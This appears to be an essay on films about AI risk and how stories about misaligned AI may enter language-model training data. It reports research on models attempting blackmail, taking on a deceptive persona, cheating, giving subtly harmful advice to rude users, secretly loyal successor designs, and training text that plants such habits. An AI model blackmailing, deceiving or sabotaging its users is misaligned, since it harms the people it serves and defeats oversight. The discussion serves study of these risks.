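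A film can also show its characters facing a choice while they can still prevent the disaster. If the inspectors at the ball-bearing factory first learn of the problem when they find the pallets, they are too late. A scene set a month earlier, in which a manager refuses to pay for an outside test of the control system, would let viewers imagine how the disaster might have been prevented. The ending can still be bleak. The committee vote in *AI 2027* does this well, since Agent 4 would have lost if two members had voted the other way. Shepherd's interest in stories about prevention fits this approach.

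The remedy a film offers has to be honest, though. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a superintelligence would be aligned, so a film that ends with a software patch fixing everything would replace despair with false comfort. Filmmakers can fairly show measures that would help without solving the problem, such as inspectors with the power to stop a system, and have a character doubt that those measures are enough.

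### Laughed at, or voted against

A film also makes it easy for opponents to dismiss anyone worried about AI as having seen too many films. This could hurt a researcher who soberly makes the same claim as the film a week later. The experiments offer little sign of a large effect, since pictures of film villains on their own and the phrase "killer robots" hardly changed opinions. But they measured support for AI and for weapons, not whether people take an expert less seriously after watching a thriller. Researchers could easily test this by showing half the participants a scene from a thriller before everyone reads the same statement by an expert.

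Most people who laugh at Skynet, the hostile AI in the Terminator films, already did so before any new film came out. A new film about an office or a factory may at least give them a different example of AI failure to picture. Since July 2026, campaigners have also been able to cite Hugging Face as a real case when someone says that AI alignment failures happen only in films.

Politics is probably the bigger danger. Al Gore had been a Democratic vice-president and presidential candidate before he presented *An Inconvenient Truth*, so viewers who disliked his party had a reason to distrust his graphs. Later polls showed no overall movement, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

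Some people who fear AI would accept a partisan fight over it, because one side would then support their cause loyally without needing to be persuaded. That seems a poor strategy for the policies these films tend to favour. An international agreement or a limit on computing power has to survive a change of government, so mild support from nearly everyone may be more useful than strong support from half the country.

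Warnings about AI do not yet seem to come from only one political or social group. On the page for its *Worldbuilding competition*, the Future of Life Institute advertises a statement against unsafe superintelligence and says its supporters include faith leaders, business pioneers, national security staff and actors. The institute is a campaign group describing its own coalition, but the list suggests that a documentary maker could find worried people whom very different viewers would trust.

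### Free advertising

Alix Dunn, who called *The AI Doc* industry propaganda, argues more broadly that films of this kind can benefit AI companies whether they show AI killing everyone or saving everyone. On Computer Says Maybe, she borrows a phrase from the scholar Ruha Benjamin and calls these stories "two sides of the same Bitcoin". She says both imply that the product is enormously powerful, which a company would like its investors to believe, and make the company's founders seem like the natural people to consult. Dunn wanted *The AI Doc* to examine power rather than technology.

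A company can profit from a true warning. Firms that sell burglar alarms benefit from news about burglaries, and the only way to find out whether the burglaries happened is to look at the houses. Dunn's argument gives viewers a good reason to check who is speaking and what they sell, but they can't use it to determine whether a trained system might pursue the wrong goal.

The objection is more serious, though, if the danger is real. Dunn doubts that systems this powerful will arrive, so for her a film that attracts investment mostly encourages a fantasy. For someone who expects superintelligence, the same investment pays for larger models sooner, and the film helps cause what it warned against. Campaigners therefore have even more reason than Dunn to consider whether their films advertise AI to investors.

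A film that concentrates on how an AI system fails should do less to promote AI companies than one that concentrates on how clever it is. A scene in which an AI outwits every general on Earth advertises the technology, but viewers who watched the forklift park across the corridor would not want to buy the factory's control system. To a customer, a misaligned system is a defective product. Valerie Veatch, the director of *Ghost in the Machine*, made much the same point on Dunn's podcast when she called the bias in OpenAI's video generator a matter of "product functionality".

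It isn't clear that AI companies regard films about doom as good publicity. Their press offices were reportedly happy with *The AI Doc*, but Google has been paying for gentler films about AI, which suggests it doesn't think frightening ones help. Companies might also want both, using frightening films to impress investors and gentler ones to reassure customers.

### How a film gets into a model

A language model can learn from a film through its script and subtitles, which may end up in the model's training text along with plot summaries, reviews and arguments about the ending. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) adds decades of forum threads, think-pieces and fan fiction about Skynet and HAL to this list. The worry is that a model trained on this text will learn that AI systems turn on people, and then behave accordingly.

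*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this might happen. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. To predict a novel or a quarrel well, it has to learn how characters of many kinds behave, including fictional robots. Later stages, called post-training, select and refine one character, the helpful assistant. If a situation is unlike anything in post-training, the model may fall back on what it learned about how AIs act in stories. In a shorter version, also titled *The persona selection model*, Anthropic writes that being an AI comes with "concerning baggage" and cites HAL and the Terminator. The company is confident that this account explains an important part of how assistants behave, but not that it explains everything.

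Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out the fear that training on text about misaligned AI could make models misaligned in an essay called *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. He later told Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that this was still "pretty hypothetical", although he thought the mechanism was probably real. Transformer also reports an actual case, in which Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's published experiments during training, probably because its training text included transcripts of the experiment. Those transcripts were research rather than fiction. News reports can enter the training text too, including Nolan's (2025) *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, which names a real model in the blackmail story.

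In May 2026, Anthropic linked that blackmail to fiction. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (Ars Technica, 2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The headline of Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, slightly overstates the research. Kutasov and colleagues named science fiction only as the most likely source, and they did not train a model without it to see whether the blackmail stopped.

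They did add stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, they added about 12,000 of these stories to other training documents. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none were written specifically about blackmail. Bad behaviour in the tests fell by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. This is good evidence that stories can influence a model, but weaker evidence about where the original problem came from, because a remedy can reduce a problem without its absence having been the cause.

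Blaming novelists and screenwriters is also convenient for an AI company, although Anthropic blamed a gap in its own training too. One science fiction writer, commenting under Transformer's article, objected that fictional AIs seize power for the same reason a real one might, because power is useful for almost any goal. Fiction can't be the only source of misalignment, since the boat that circled the lagoon and the agent that ran past the coin were not trained on stories.

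### Four models with different reading

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea directly by training four small language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that models process. The first model got ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed documents about AI and about menacing non-human minds such as HAL, roughly 9 percent of the pretraining text. The third and fourth got ordinary text with about 1 percent artificial documents added, which showed AIs behaving badly for the third model and behaving well for the fourth. These documents imitated research papers, news articles, science fiction and film plot summaries.

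The researchers then gave the models thousands of questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned but tempting. In one question, inspired by *AI 2027*, an AI has to design its successor and can make the new system loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Only some of the questions covered situations that also appeared in the artificial documents. The percentages show how often each model chose the misaligned answer before any post-training.

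| Training text | Situations in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made a considerable difference, which supports Turner's suspicion. But the filter removed fiction, news and technical research together, so it's unclear how much of the difference was due to films. Text about good AIs had a much larger effect than text about bad ones. Adding billions of tokens about bad AIs raised the rate of misaligned answers by only six points, and not at all in situations the documents didn't cover.

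More surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on extra material about bad AIs chose misaligned answers less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned a clearer concept of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. The model trained on examples of good AIs still did best. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, it gave misaligned answers 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

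These were small models tested on multiple-choice questions, with one training run for each kind of text and fairly simple post-training. In most settings in OpenAI's follow-up, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, documents about misaligned AI reportedly brought the same improvement as documents about aligned AI, perhaps because either kind makes the idea of alignment more prominent in the model. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that good examples help under favourable conditions, but that a small amount of conflicting material later in training can cancel the benefit. So developers can't rely on uplifting stories, and the influence of frightening ones may be just as easy to cancel.

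### What one more film would add

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* calls any single piece of writing "a drop in the ocean". The project wrote *AI 2027*, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but a rough calculation supports it. If a successful film inspired 10,000 reviews, articles and forum threads of 1,000 words each, they would total 10 million words, or about 13 million tokens, and the script would add almost nothing to that. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of bad AI behaviour, over 400 times as much, to raise misaligned answers by six percentage points. If the effect were proportional to the amount of text, the film would raise them by about 0.015 percentage points.

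It might not grow in proportion, and researchers don't yet know whether the share of the text or the number of documents matters more. In one experiment, Anthropic reduced a model's bad behaviour by training it on 14 million tokens of stories, about as much text as the imaginary film would generate. But the model saw those stories in concentrated form after pretraining, while reviews of a film would be scattered among unrelated text.

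The AI Futures Project also argues that post-training matters more than pretraining and will matter even more as companies devote a larger share of their computing power to post-training. It cites a 2025 experiment by Hu at Anthropic, in which a version of Claude cheated more after being trained on fake documents saying that Claude constantly cheats. Even simple post-training on its behaviour removed most of the difference.

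*Story Imprinting* (September 2026) is less reassuring. Researchers gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, further training on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help becomes rude, and the helper, still friendly, starts to give subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice 16 percent of the time when a user turned rude in an ordinary chat, but never when users were polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so with rude users 0.9 percent of the time.

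Fewer than 2 percent of the stories were enough to teach the model a new habit, and they contained no AI characters. Like Anthropic's stories, though, these came in a concentrated dose after pretraining. The experiment shows that a few stories can have a large effect when a developer chooses to train on them, which is different from a film appearing in a scrape of the internet.

The researchers also found that the model copied helpful characters more readily than dismissive ones, apparently because they resemble the assistant it has learned to be. It even copied characters from Yale and Cambridge more than characters from less famous universities. If the same holds for fictional AIs in pretraining data, which nobody seems to have shown, the Terminator may be fairly harmless there, and a model would be more likely to copy a courteous office assistant that quietly sabotages its user. The office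 assistant would also be a more accurate portrayal of misalignment.

This is a weak reason to make inaccurate films. Developers choose what goes into their training text, and they can filter out stories about dangerous AI or label them as bad examples. Filmmakers can give a fictional system an invented name instead of Claude or GPT, so that later models are less likely to take the story to be about them. They can also ask AI companies not to collect the script. Nobody can stop people from discussing a film, and a campaign to stop them from discussing misalignment would remove most of the reason to make the film.

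### Films from a company that sells AI

Other sponsors have paid for different stories. In April 2025, Google and Range Media Partners, a talent and production company, launched AI on Screen, an 18-month programme to commission short films. Google's *A short film program to explore AI on screen* says that films have shaped how AI developed and can "explore and showcase the ways we want to coexist with this technology". MediaPost reports that the partners hoped some of the shorts would lead to feature films. Google's *Building a community-led future for AI in film with Sundance Institute* says the films are about AI but not made with it.

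Michael Keaton directed the first, *Sweetwater*, and stars in it with Kyra Sedgwick. His son Sean Douglas wrote it. A dead celebrity's son visits his childhood home and meets an AI-run hologram of his mother, which forces him to face his grief. Google's *AI on Screen premiere* describes the subject as "generative ghosts", or digital versions of people who have died, and names *Lucid* as the next film. *Sweetwater* may be moving, and it raises a real question, but in Google's description the difficulty is how the son feels about the hologram, and nothing there suggests that the system pursues a goal of its own.

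Film Stories quotes the Los Angeles Times as saying that the programme would "portray AI in a less nightmarish light". Newcombe's article about 100 Zeros, a related venture between Google and Range, is titled *Google Is Getting Into the Movie Business to Produce Pro-Tech Propaganda*. Google has an obvious interest, since it sells AI and wants people to feel comfortable with it. But its call for ideas was fairly open. As quoted by eWeek, Google invited thrillers as well as dramas and preferred stories that fit its "vision of exploring the future of AI".

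The Future of Life Institute deserves the same scrutiny, since a non-profit needs donors who think its cause is urgent. Google assumes in its announcement that people will want to coexist with AI, and the Institute assumed a threat in the contest that *Writing Doom* won. Google might find it hardest to support a thriller about a search company whose assistant disables its own off switch. The Institute could hardly have given its top prize, under its own judging criteria, to a film in which the danger turns out to be imaginary.

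The Institute also ran a worldbuilding contest that offered up to $100,000 for visions of a good future with AI, because it considered media depictions "overwhelmingly dystopian". The contest drew 144 teams from 44 countries. Each team had to describe the year 2045 through a timeline starting in 2022, two accounts of a day in somebody's life, and a piece of art, music or video. The rules required a world where AGI had existed for at least five years, there had been no major war or other global catastrophe, and the future looked bright.

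These rules are as slanted as those of the later contest, but in the opposite direction. The Institute said openly that it wanted hopeful visions, not predictions. But under its rules, people in 2045 have already lived with AGI for years without disaster, so a team could win readers over with charming details of daily life and skip the hardest part of the story, which is how anyone got the AI to do what they wanted. The Institute did require the worlds to be plausible, and a careful team could use the timeline to explain this.

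A hologram that helps a man grieve and a pleasant afternoon in 2045 have little in common with the good examples that worked for Tice and colleagues, which often showed an AI considering a harmful action in a high-stakes situation and deciding against it. A film could show such a decision at the ball-bearing factory. The control system could calculate that the pallets by the door were protecting nearly 6,000 bearings, and then send the forklift to clear them away anyway. For a few seconds, the audience wouldn't know which way the forklift would turn. The writer would still have to explain why this system moved the pallets when the other one didn't, and engineers can't yet build a system that they know will move them.
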